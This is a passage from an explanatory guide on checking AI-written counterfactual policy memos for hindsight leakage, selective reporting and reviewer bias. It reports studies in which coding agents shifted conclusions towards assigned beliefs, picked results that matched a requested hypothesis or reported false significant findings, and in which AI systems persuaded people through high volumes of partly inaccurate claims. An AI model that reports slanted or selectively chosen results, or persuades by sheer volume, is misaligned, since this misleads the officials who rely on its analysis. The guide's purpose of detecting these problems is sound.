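El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which the search had revealed the answer. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it. Someone who saw only the second score would overestimate the model's forecasting ability.

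Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe subtler problems in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A search engine ranks old pages using today's knowledge. When they searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Removing every page that mentions later events doesn't solve this and can even add a bias, because an updated page may originally have contained evidence for the outcome that didn't happen, and that evidence is lost with the page.

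The choice of question can also give away the outcome. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a tester can already grade the question in 2025, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a reviewer who asks how likely it seemed in 2019 that the rival would build its own parts factory hints that it did. It is safer to ask for all the ways the ban could have failed, with a probability for each.

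Paleka and colleagues also doubt that a high score on past questions shows skill. A model may have copied odds from the human forecasting sites that supplied the questions. A high score may also come from a gamble. If a model assumes one winner of an even presidential election and answers every related question accordingly, it has a 50% chance of an excellent score, while a properly cautious forecaster would rank in the middle. A company's claim that its model forecasts as well as experts is therefore weak evidence that the model can judge what a cabinet should have foreseen.

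### Later facts in the model itself

Even without web access, an AI system can draw on a great deal of information about what happened after 2019, because it was trained on later text. Telling it to ignore that information doesn't work reliably. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They compared forecasts of events that the training data probably covered with forecasts of events after training. If the models had actually ignored the later information, the two sets of scores should have been about equal. The instruction removed 48% of the difference between them. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the subjects of many policy memos.

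A comparison of two models suggests that the later events were not simply harder to predict. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached roughly the end of 2024, had a Brier score of 0.136 on questions settled in the last quarter of that year. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204 on the same questions. The two models scored about the same on events that neither could have known about.

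Reading the model's reasoning doesn't expose the problem. When models trained to reason at length were told to forget, 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no later facts, yet they showed more leakage than the other models. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found the reverse on questions such as when Tokyo would hold its Olympics, as seen from 2018. The right answer is 2020, because nobody knew then that a pandemic would delay the games. Ordinary models adjusted their answers to such questions only about 19% of the time, compared with about 71% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The tests may measure different things, since a reasoning model can work out which answer a person in 2018 would have given while its probabilities still shift towards what happened.

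A date alone can prompt a model to recall what happened at the time. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly economic data with the true date, a false date or no date, and asked for market predictions. When data from calm months carried the dates of a financial crisis, many models' predictions turned pessimistic. All six models from 2026 followed the false date to a significant degree. Removing the date doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may identify the period from other details. For GPT-5.4-mini, those details accounted for more than half of the total effect.

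### Why a date filter isn't enough

Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*, examined leakage through documents and leakage through training together. They had AI agents collect local background for 11 studies, including a 2008 trial of cash grants in Uganda, to help predict who would benefit most. The background had to come from before each study. A second model, called an encoder, turned the collected text into numbers for the statistical analysis. They proved a limit on how much those numbers can reveal about a later fact:

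I(Z; Ψ | C) ≤ kβ + I(S; Ψ | φ, C).

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another, Z is the encoder's output, Ψ is the later fact, and C is the training text from before the study. On the right, k is the number of later training records that mention the fact, β is the most that any one record can influence the encoder, S is the text that the agent collected, and φ is the encoder's internal settings. A date filter affects only the last term, through S, and leaves kβ unchanged. Even the last term may not fall to zero, because an agent that knows what happened later can let that knowledge influence which old pages it chooses and how it summarises them. Nobody knows β for commercial models, so the formula shows where leaks can occur but not how large they are.

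One agent's filter removed pages dated after the cutoff but kept undated ones, while the other agent's filter accepted only pages with a confirmed date before the cutoff. The stricter filter is safer but can leave little to read, and in a study of civic honesty the second agent's text was much less useful for prediction.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues then looked for leaks in encoders trained only on text up to 2007, 2014 or 2024. In one probe, they gave these encoders old biographies of people who were alive when the biographies were written. If knowledge of the deaths had leaked into the output of encoders with later cutoffs, that output should have predicted the year of death better, but it showed no consistent improvement. A similar probe with 13 pairs of cities, where an earthquake later struck only one city in each pair, also found no clear leak.

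A probe that finds nothing may just be insensitive. One probe recovered the year of death almost perfectly when the researchers wrote it at the start of a biography, but missed it completely when they wrote it at the end, because the probe read only the first 16 word fragments.

They also planted a leak by training two versions of a small model on texts that were identical except for one record, which gave an invented person's year of death as 2031 in one version and 2041 in the other. A probe could identify the version from an earlier biography with neither year in it 92.8% of the time, even after the researchers had added random noise to the model's settings. That much noise had already badly damaged the model's language, so adding noise is not a practical way to erase a fact. These results concern encoders, not models that write advice, but they show that a single record can leave a trace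 that no date filter on documents would catch.

The most direct remedy for hindsight is a model trained only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained only on text up to its year. The 2018 model's training text could not include reports of a ban in 2019. Such models are too weak to write a policy memo, but *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing one with an ordinary model of similar size to gauge how much later knowledge helps.

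Text from after the cutoff date can still end up in these models' training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931. The model had still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some of the documents had wrong dates or modern introductions.

### Checking the memo for hindsight

A reviewer can adapt Fischhoff's experiment by first removing the names and dates from the cabinet's file, so that the model is unlikely to recognise the case. The reviewer then gives the file to three separate sessions, telling the second that the rival later built its own parts factory and the third that it never managed to. Each session is asked how likely a factory should have seemed to the cabinet. If the answers are 35%, 60% and 20%, knowledge of the outcome moves the estimate by up to 40 points, and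 the memo's verdict on the cabinet isn't reliable. The test measures how strongly a stated outcome affects the model's estimate, but doesn't show what information about the real case the model retains from training.

An auditor can test for hindsight by asking the model to forecast, from the standpoint of March 2019, events that almost nobody foresaw, such as whether the Tokyo Olympics would take place on schedule. A high probability of delay would be a clear sign that information from after that date has leaked into the answer. An answer without obvious hindsight is little evidence that the model is free of leakage, since a model can suppress information about a famous event and still use information about an obscure one.

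The ministry's own papers from before the vote are the best material for judging the cabinet, as long as the reviewer uses the copies filed at the time and not later revisions. If the AI system's answers still change with the outcome, a person should judge the cabinet from those papers instead. The system can still help assess what would have happened without the ban, since later evidence can be used for that question.

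## Detecting a conclusion selected from many defensible analyses

An analysis can be sound at every step and still mislead if someone ran many sound analyses and reported only the one with the most welcome result. Suppose a tax has no effect on unemployment, and an AI system runs 20 independent tests for an effect, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one test shows a significant effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but an AI system can easily run hundreds of them.

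An analysis path is one complete sequence of choices about data, variables, method and reporting. Checking an estimate for errors, as described earlier, tests the path the author reported but can't show how many others the author tried.

### Choices that tilt a counterfactual

Levy warns against "counterfactuals of convenience", which people build to support a preferred reading of history or a political position. He notes that politicians defend their policies by claiming that the alternatives would have led to disaster. The export ban example, whose details are invented, shows how much room there is for this.

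| Choice | A supporter of the ban could pick | An opponent could pick |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent | The cabinet does nothing about the rival | The cabinet spends the money on its own manufacturers |
| Baseline | Free trade, which makes the delay two years | Strict licensing, which makes it two months |
| Time horizon | The end of 2019, before the rival opened its parts factory | The end of 2026, when the factory has replaced the imports |
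| Outcome | The date of the rival's prototype | The sales that home manufacturers lost |
| Standard of plausibility | Documents must show that licensing could have worked | Documents must show that free trade would have been dangerous |

Three options for each of the first four choices give 81 combinations, and an author can pick any of them without writing a false sentence.

A double standard of plausibility is the hardest of these to notice because it runs through the whole text. An author might reject licensing because the cabinet papers contain no evidence for it, then accept on general principle that free trade would have let the rival race ahead. A reviewer can apply Levy's rule of testing rival claims alike by listing every objection to the alternatives in the memo, deleting the words that identify each alternative, and checking whether the same objections apply to the preferred scenario.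 If the objection to licensing is that "officials would have needed a year to draft the rules", the reviewer should ask how long the ban took to draft.

### Opposite beliefs, same data

Human analysts seldom record the analyses they abandon, but AI agents can log theirs. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) uses such logs to study how beliefs affect an analysis. Its main data came from a project in which dozens of human teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The teams' conclusions tended to match their views on immigration.

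Miao and colleagues gave the same survey data to multiple instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half of the agents read a paragraph describing them as scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and the other half read that they wanted much looser ones. The prompt instructed every agent to analyse the data rigorously, without specifying what to find. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing the results of one round before designing the next. It then had to choose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

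The human teams with opposing views differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. The two groups of agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The agents exaggerated the statistical strength of their findings far more than people did. Their z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7 between the two groups, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

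The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes. The agents still disagreed in the direction of their beliefs by 0.8 points, 40% of the gap with the unshuffled data. Agents with opposing beliefs also reached different conclusions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

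Reviewers passed most of the reports. An AI reviewer running on a different model, GPT-5.4, found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%) and passed reports from both sides about equally often. People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the reports, three people to each, without knowing that an AI had written them. In 31 of the 40 cases, at least two of the three passed the report. All the reviewers read a summary of the chosen model and knew nothing about the other 99 models.

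### How the bias got in

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results. The gap grew each round as they explored different kinds of model. For example, two agents found nearly identical negative effects early on. The one opposed to immigration took this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The one in favour suspected that differences between countries were distorting the comparison, and planned to control for them. That is a good objection, but an even-handed analyst would raise it whichever way the result pointed.

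The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analysts can count the foreign-born people living in a country (the stock) or the people moving in and out (the flow), and both are defensible. Using stocks cut the odds of a positive conclusion to about a ninth, while using flows multiplied them by five. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for agents that favoured immigration as for agents that opposed it.

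Bias also entered when the agents chose what to report. In all four subjects, the final choice was closer to the agent's assigned belief than the average model from its tenth round.

A reviewer needs different comparisons to detect bias in which results an agent reports and bias in which models it tries. If an agent's last ten models put the effect of a tax at half a point on average and the agent reports two points, the reviewer can detect the selection by comparing the report with the agent's own log. But if the agent only ever tried models that give two points, the log will look consistent, and the reviewer has to compare it with the analyses that other analysts would have run.

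### When a stated belief changed nothing

A month earlier, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) had reported a different result from a similar experiment on the same question. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each per prompt. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy barely changed the agents' average estimates. The number of runs that supported this hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

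An instruction to find support had a much larger effect. When the prompt asked the agents to "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis", Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex supported it in 5, up from 3. But the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative only rose from 19% to 26%, a change within the margin of error. The instruction mainly affected the conclusion Claude Code drew from its estimates, so anyone who checked only the estimates would have missed the effect.

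The designs probably explain why a stated belief mattered in one experiment and not in the other.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agents designed new models after seeing earlier results | Agents wrote a plan before running anything and had to follow it |
| Outcomes | Agents could choose among six survey questions | Agents had to cover all six |
| Report | One model out of 100 | All the models, and a verdict |
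| Reminders | The prompt told agents to recall their perspective before each round | The prompt told agents not to tune their results |

An agent that reports all its models doesn't pick a preferred one, and an agent that plans before seeing results can't use them to guide its search. Miao and colleagues also fixed the outcome and the immigration measure in advance, and a gap remained, so freedom over those two choices can't be the whole explanation. The two teams also used different models, and neither tested the design differences one at a time.

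Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) report in *Inference After Coding Agents* that the latest generation of models seems to resist being steered by a stated belief. But an ordinary request for something interesting can still produce false findings. They gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, compared with 5% for a valid test. A reviewer who obtains the prompt behind a memo should therefore look for requests for a "compelling" or "strong" case as well as for leading questions.

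### Calculating an m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the results that other analysts could have reported. It is the probability that a defensible analysis path, on the same data and question, would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value instead concerns what would happen if we repeated one analysis on new data.

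They estimate it with a procedure called the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. Fix the data, the question and the number to compare, such as the size of an effect or its z-statistic.
2. Have a language model write short descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, and add one with no stated belief.
3. Run several agents with each description and log every analysis they try.
4. Have a different model review each analysis, and discard those with major errors.
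5. Count how many of the remaining results are at least as extreme as the reported one.

Suppose an AI-written memo claims that a payroll tax raised unemployment by two percentage points. The reviewer collects 200 defensible analysis paths, and 6 of them give an effect of two points or more. The m-value is 6 / 200, or 0.03.

That is the right figure if the reviewer decided beforehand to look only for exaggeration. If a suspiciously low estimate would have counted too, the reviewer should use the two-sided version, which is the standard one:

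m(t) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)},

where t is the reported result and T is the result of a path drawn at random. This gives 0.06. Anyone who treats 0.05 as a threshold could reach either verdict, so the reviewer should choose the version before counting. The sample also limits precision. With 200 independent paths, the standard error of the 0.03 is about 0.012, so the true share could easily be 1% or 5%.

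Miao and colleagues spent about $1.68 per agent run, so 200 analyses would cost $336 if each came from its own run. They paid much less per analysis because each run logged about 100. In total, they spent about $100 to generate over 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed review. Two runs would supply 200 analyses for $3.36, but analyses from the same run resemble one another, so an auditor would learn little from them about what other analysts might do.

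On immigration, the middle 95% of the agents' analyses had z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support anything from a strong negative effect to a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect sizes spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been distributed like the agents' analyses. One analysis by a team opposed to immigration had a z-statistic of −12.2 and a two-sided m-value of 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses went as far in that direction.

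Miao and colleagues think that selective reporting by the human teams accounts for much of this excess. But about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some of these analyses may look extreme only because the agents explored too narrow a range.

### Who decides what is defensible

The m-value depends on which paths pass the review, and reviewers disagree about that. Agreement among the human experts was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. But if the AI reviewer passed 86% of those 40, as it did overall, two reviewers who passed reports at random would have agreed about as often, because both would have passed most of them. Miao and colleagues use a statistic meant for such lopsided ratings and call the agreement moderate.

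Another approach is to list the defensible options before seeing any results. Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents do this for 324 finance papers in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*. One agent, the "choice auditor", rated the options for each decision and fixed a grid of combinations. Other agents then estimated a total of 62,409 results. On average, 68% of a paper's alternative analyses gave an effect in the same direction as the published one, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10.

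The auditor sometimes excluded a choice used in the original paper. Restoring those choices raised the average only from 23% to 26% among the affected papers, so the auditor's strictness explains little of the fragility. Poor reconstruction may explain more, since the agents reproduced only 42% of the papers' main estimates. The average was 41% for papers whose estimates they reproduced and 14% for the rest.

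The choice of beliefs in step 2 matters too. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extreme opponent of immigration would make extreme negative results look normal, even though the data and the report stayed the same. A ministry could make a doubtful memo look normal in the same way. The reviewer should therefore fix the descriptions in advance and check whether leaving out any one of them changes the m-value much.

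Agents from different companies can also share blind spots. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set of paths with Codex, the human analyses ranked in almost the same order as before, with a correlation of 0.93. This agreement doesn't show that the agents cover everything a competent person might try. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, the two agents' models resembled each other more than they resembled human models. A quarter of the human teams included countries in Eastern Europe, for example, while Claude Code did so in 10% of its runs and Codex in 5%.

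### When the unusual analysis is the best one

Suppose 194 of the 200 paths on the payroll tax make the before-and-after comparison from the earlier example and give about two points. The other six add comparison regions and give half a point. A memo that reports half a point will have the better estimate but a one-sided m-value of 0.03, while one that reports two points will look typical.

A low m-value is therefore a reason to find out which choice separates the report from the other analyses. Often there is only one. In 16% of the finance papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, a single choice decided whether the claim held up. The memo's author should defend that choice with a reason that would have been just as good before anyone saw the results, such as "Unemployment was rising everywhere that year."

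It would also be wrong to demand that a finding survive every defensible analysis. Gao and Xiao reject that standard because a real effect can lose significance when an analytic option adds noise or changes what the analysis measures. They worry that the standard would encourage authors to report only the checks that pass.

### Replaying the agent on different data

Gunsilius and colleagues instead test for selection by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the data. After an agent has reported its analysis, they draw many random subsets of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the whole, and run the agent's finished code on them. The analysis looks at least as impressive as in the report on some subsets and weaker on the others. They then start fresh agents on both kinds of subset and record how often the agents pick the same analysis on each kind. If they pick it more often where it looks impressive,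 they are choosing the analysis by its results.

The corrected p-value is

p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀),

where p is the reported p-value, a₁ is how often fresh agents pick the analysis when it looks at least that good, and a₀ is how often they pick it otherwise. If p is 0.03, a₁ is 60% and a₀ is 20%, the corrected value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, and the finding is no longer significant at the 5% level.

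Agents can choose an analysis based on its result even when they try not to. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result was significant. Agents sometimes adjust their p-values for the number of tests they ran, but according to Gunsilius and colleagues, this doesn't solve the problem, because the agents decide which tests to count after looking at the data.

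The replay test can't detect a constant lean. An agent that always measures immigration by stocks will choose the same analysis whatever the data look like, so a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. An m-value could reveal the lean if other agents use flows. The replay test also needs independent units, such as unrelated households, so it can't be used on a single country's history or on regions that affect one another, both of which are common in policy work. It also assumes that no person revised the prompt after seeing earlier results.

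Neither calculation applies directly to a claim like the two-year delay, which rests on documents and judgement. A reviewer can still use the idea by asking a model, in 20 fresh sessions, to choose a baseline, an end date and an outcome for judging the ban before estimating its effect. If only one session uses free trade as the baseline, as the memo does, the memo's author needs to justify that choice.

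### Plans, logs and decision rules

The ministry can prevent much of the problem by taking easier precautions before the work starts. The simplest is a written plan that fixes the antecedent, baseline, time horizon, outcome and main method.

A plan filed in advance is weak protection if the analyst could already have run the analysis. When a language model does the measuring, for instance by judging which of 5,000 customs forms look evasive, an analyst can try many prompts, keep the one that gives the desired count, and then file it as the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests committing to the prompt and settings, then using the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried. In the paper's two tests, about 73% of the set-ups that had produced a false effect on one model failed to do so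 on the next. The rest produced a false effect again, so committing to a future model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

With ordinary policy data, the ministry can give the AI system only half of the regions to explore freely. The system then commits to one analysis, and someone else runs it on the other half. This makes the estimate less precise, and it works poorly if the two halves influence each other.

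The reviewer should also ask for the full logs that the system saved as it worked, not a summary it wrote afterwards. The logs should show how many analyses it ran, which baselines it tried, and what it did after an unwelcome result. A short log doesn't prove that the search was short, because a user can delete earlier sessions. The reviewer can still list the choices most likely to overturn the claim and ask the author about each. Gao and Xiao's agents listed such choices for the finance papers, and the papers did not mention 42% of them.

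The memo itself should show a few alternative results, because readers seldom imagine them. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 48 participants in which people who saw a single extreme result rarely thought of other ways to analyse the data. Participants relied less on the extreme result when they also saw other analysis paths. Showing nine paths helped little more than showing three.

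Finally, the ministry should decide in advance which results would justify which advice. For the export ban, the rule could be "extend the ban only if the estimated delay is at least a year compared with both free trade and the 2018 licensing rules". Alizadeh and colleagues think that missing rules explain much of Claude Code's jump from 2 supportive verdicts to 18. When the prompt asked for support, 12 of the 20 plans contained no explicit rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis. But the total of 18 means that at least six of the eight runs with a rule supported it too. So a rule offers little protection if the agent writes it after reading a slanted request. The official should write the rule before asking the question, and the agent should not be able to change it.

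### Reporting selection without proving intent

A memo rarely shows whether anyone meant to slant it. An official may have asked for a favourable answer, the prompt may have contained a belief, or the system may have selected a striking result over a dull one. Alizadeh and colleagues warn against treating even Claude Code's 18 supportive verdicts as deliberate manipulation, since the agent may just have been following instructions.

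These tests may not establish intent, so the reviewer should report only what they show about the analysis. For example, the author can check and answer the finding that "the two-point estimate depends on leaving out the comparison regions, and 194 of 200 other analyses gave a smaller effect". The same evidence can't support the accusation that "the system was biased towards the minister". If the prompt contains an explicit request for a particular conclusion, the reviewer should quote it in the audit.

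## Guarding against the reviewer's own errors

A reviewer can accept a weak counterfactual claim, or reject a sound one, because of faults in their own judgement. Psychologists have measured several of these faults. An AI-written memo can trigger them without anyone intending it, leading the reviewer to agree with claims that the memo's evidence doesn't justify.

### Rejecting pasts that threaten a theory

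Expertise only partly protects reviewers from error. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts to judge scenarios in which history nearly went differently. The experts tended to reject scenarios that threatened the covering laws they believed in. A covering law is a general rule that explains particular events, such as the rule that nuclear deterrence prevents war between great powers. Someone who believes that rule has a motive to deny that the Cuban missile crisis could easily have ended in war.

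Such a rejection may still be correct, since a theory well supported by other cases is evidence about this one. But if the missile crisis is one of the main cases supporting deterrence theory, an expert who dismisses the near miss because "deterrence works" is reasoning circularly.

Political loyalty has a similar effect. Earlier research had found that people mostly imagine how things could have been better. *Polarized imagination* reports four studies, with 1,186 Democrats and Republicans, in which people tended to imagine and endorse better or worse alternatives depending on which suited their politics. In an example from *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency* (Effron, Epstude and Roese, 2024), Republicans tended to agree that the Covid-19 situation would be "a whole lot better" if Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, while Democrats tended to agree that it would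 be "a whole lot worse".

Two reviewers could agree on what would have happened without the export ban and still give it very different weight. Among people who agreed that a catastrophic cyberattack had nearly happened under President Biden, Trump supporters blamed Biden more than Biden supporters did. Reviewers should therefore decide how much a counterfactual claim matters to the recommendation before testing the claim.

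### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Tetlock and Lebow also found the opposite error. When experts imagined alternative outcomes in detail, they gave those outcomes higher probabilities, to the point that the total for all possible outcomes exceeded one.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival would have had its prototype by the end of 2023 without the ban, and a 60% chance that it would not. The memo then describes four ways the rival could have succeeded, and the reviewer gives each a probability. (All these figures are invented.)

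| Without the ban | First estimate | After reading the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Officials license the parts | | 25% |
| An allied supplier sells them | | 20% |
| Engineers design a machine that doesn't need them | | 15% |
| The rival learns to make them early | | 10% |
| Ready by the end of 2023, in total | 40% | 70% |
| Not ready | 60% | 60% |
| All possibilities | 100% | 130% |

Each route comes with its own reasons, so each seems to deserve a respectable number. "Not ready" stays a bare phrase, although it covers just as many stories, and nothing prompts the reviewer to lower it. (The four routes must exclude one another for this sum to be a fair test. If the rival could have used two at once, the separate figures would count some successes twice.)

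A total of 130% shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which. The reviewer may have overlooked a real route at first, in which case 40% was too low. Dividing by the total gives 70 / 130, or 54%, which still favours the side described in scenarios. If someone then describes four ways the rival could have failed, such as a budget cut or a faulty test, and the reviewer gives them 105% in total, the corrected estimate is 70 / 175, or 40% again. This matches the original estimate exactly only because both sides are inflated by the same factor in this example, which won't happen with real scenarios.

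A model can write forty routes with dates, suppliers and named officials in minutes, while a human analyst might need a day to write four, so AI-written memos seem especially likely to cause this inflation. This is an inference, because the experts in the 2001 research were not reading AI-written scenarios. The inflation also complicates the earlier advice that an author with a long chain of events must name the other routes to the same outcome, since a reviewer who scores those routes one by one will probably overrate them.

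Extra detail can mislead within a single story too. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) distinguish how normal an event seems from how probable it is. Hearing that the favourite lost the first set of a tennis match can be more surprising than hearing that they lost the first set and won the match. Yet the second event can't be more probable, because it requires the first to happen as well. A memo can likewise make an early prototype seem less strange by adding a purchase that leads up to it, although the addition makes the whole story less likely.

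### Undoing the unusual event

Kahneman and Miller describe an experiment about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives through a red light and hits his car. In one version, Jones left work at his usual time but took an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he took his usual route but left early. Readers had to complete the family's thought, "If only...". In more than 80% of the answers that mentioned the time or the route, readers changed the unusual one back to normal, although changing either would have saved him.

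The general effect has held up fairly well. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (Kutscher and Feldman, 2018) repeated three related experiments with 684 participants in two preregistered studies. People again expected more regret from a driver who had an accident on an unusual route, and from a man who gave a lift to a robber when he rarely picked up hitchhikers. The third result did not replicate, as people did not award significantly more compensation to a robbery victim who was in a shop he didn't usually visit. These experiments measured regret and compensation, so their support for the "if only" result is indirect.

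This tendency is one reason an analyst may dwell on a minister's vote and overlook a weak customs service, as in the earlier example. Scoblic and colleagues suspect that it affects China specialists. They call the famous turning points in US–China relations "red herring hinges" and suggest that the real turning points may be mundane changes whose effects spread slowly. They offer this as a possible explanation for their pilot's results but did not test it.

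Wording can also affect which alternatives a reader imagines. Kahneman and Miller point out that "It was Tom who set fire to the hotel" prompts us to imagine a different arsonist, but not a hotel that never burned. Similarly, a reader of "It was the ban that delayed the prototype" starts looking for other causes of the delay and may never ask whether the prototype was delayed at all.

### The comparison that the memo emphasises

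Readers can also reach opposite verdicts from identical data. *Calculated Comparisons* (Amemiya, Heyman and Walker, 2024) showed 240 people a graph of invented virus cases in five places. Only Hawaii had adopted a policy, and its cases then fell. Cases also fell in two of the other places but kept rising in the remaining two. One pair were US states and the other were islands, and participants read in a news story which pair was the better guide to Hawaii.

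Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the policy had caused the fall. When the story favoured the pair with rising cases, students and online adults both averaged about 75. When it favoured the pair with falling cases, students averaged 52 and the adults 40.

This wasn't necessarily irrational, because the story attributed the advice to scientists and gave reasons. But everyone could see all five lines, so including the rival baseline somewhere in a memo may not be enough to protect its readers. When the researchers showed 43 students a similar graph without favouring either pair, their verdicts tended to match the comparison with the places most like the one with the policy. In a second study, participants playing politicians tended to show the public the comparison that suited their assigned position. An AI system instructed to make a strong case could easily do the same.

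### Excusing a false statement

Suppose the memo says that inspectors seized a shipment in 2018, and the reviewer finds that they didn't. The AI system replies that they would have seized it if the paperwork had arrived on time. That reply shouldn't make the error less serious, but it may well make the reviewer more forgiving.

Effron and colleagues review experiments in which people judged a lie as less unethical after imagining how it could have been true, especially if the lie fitted their politics. They give the example of the Trump administration's false claim about the size of the 2017 inauguration crowd, followed by the suggestion that more people would have come if the weather had been nicer. Effron published the first of these experiments in 2018. Helgason and Effron later found similar leniency towards falsehoods that might become true, but this isn't an independent replication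 because Effron worked on both papers.

These experiments measured how harshly people judged a falsehood, and a reviewer grading a memo's errors makes a similar judgement. The reviewer is safer writing down the error and the recommendation that depends on it before asking the system to explain it.

### Out-argued by a machine

AI systems are also very good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared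 with a chat about a non-political topic. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Volume seems to explain much of the AI systems' advantage. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also had almost no sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to their feeling that their partner had made things up.

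These results don't show that an AI-written memo would fool a specialist. The participants were paid survey-takers with no duty to check anything, and they chatted for about 14 minutes rather than reading a document with its sources at hand. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, but knowing more than other survey-takers doesn't make someone an expert. Among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that is too late to help a ministry that must decide this week.

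The findings apply most directly when the reviewer asks follow-up questions, because that exchange is a text conversation with an AI system. If the reviewer challenges one weak assumption and receives six new arguments, the assumption is still weak. The reviewer can ask for one claim at a time, with its source, and check it before continuing. Short answers won't remove the AI's influence, since even the restricted AI was as persuasive as champion debaters.

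### Six safeguards

Some safeguards have experimental support, at least in a similar setting. For others, the case is an argument from the errors that people make.

| Safeguard | Basis |
|---|---|
| Write down an estimate before reading the memo | Argument: it makes any later shift visible, much as the before-and-after ratings did for Hackenburg and colleagues. |
| Judge the total probability before its parts | Partial test: Tetlock and Lebow's experts gave higher probabilities when they imagined the alternatives in detail. |
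| Require equal detail for the rival scenario | Partial test: when Amemiya and colleagues favoured neither pair of places, students tended to follow the more similar one. The study did not vary how detailed the scenarios were. |
| Have one reviewer argue that the outcome would have happened anyway | Argument: people readily undo an unusual decision and neglect routine causes. |
| Apply the same test to a claim one dislikes | Argument: experts and partisans both favour the pasts that suit them. |
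| Keep the AI system's answers short | Partial test in another setting: the AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when the researchers limited both the length and the speed of its replies. They did not test length alone. |

For the first two, a colleague can give the reviewer the restated claim and the ministry's records, but not the memo. The reviewer writes down "40% ready by the end of 2023, 60% not", with reasons, and only then reads the four routes. If the estimate rises to 65%, the reviewer must name the evidence that raised it. A licence that officials approved in February 2019 is a good reason. If the only reason is that the scenario now feels more real, the estimate should go back to 40%. The first estimate can also be wrong, and it may already contain hindsight, since the reviewer probably knows how things turned out.

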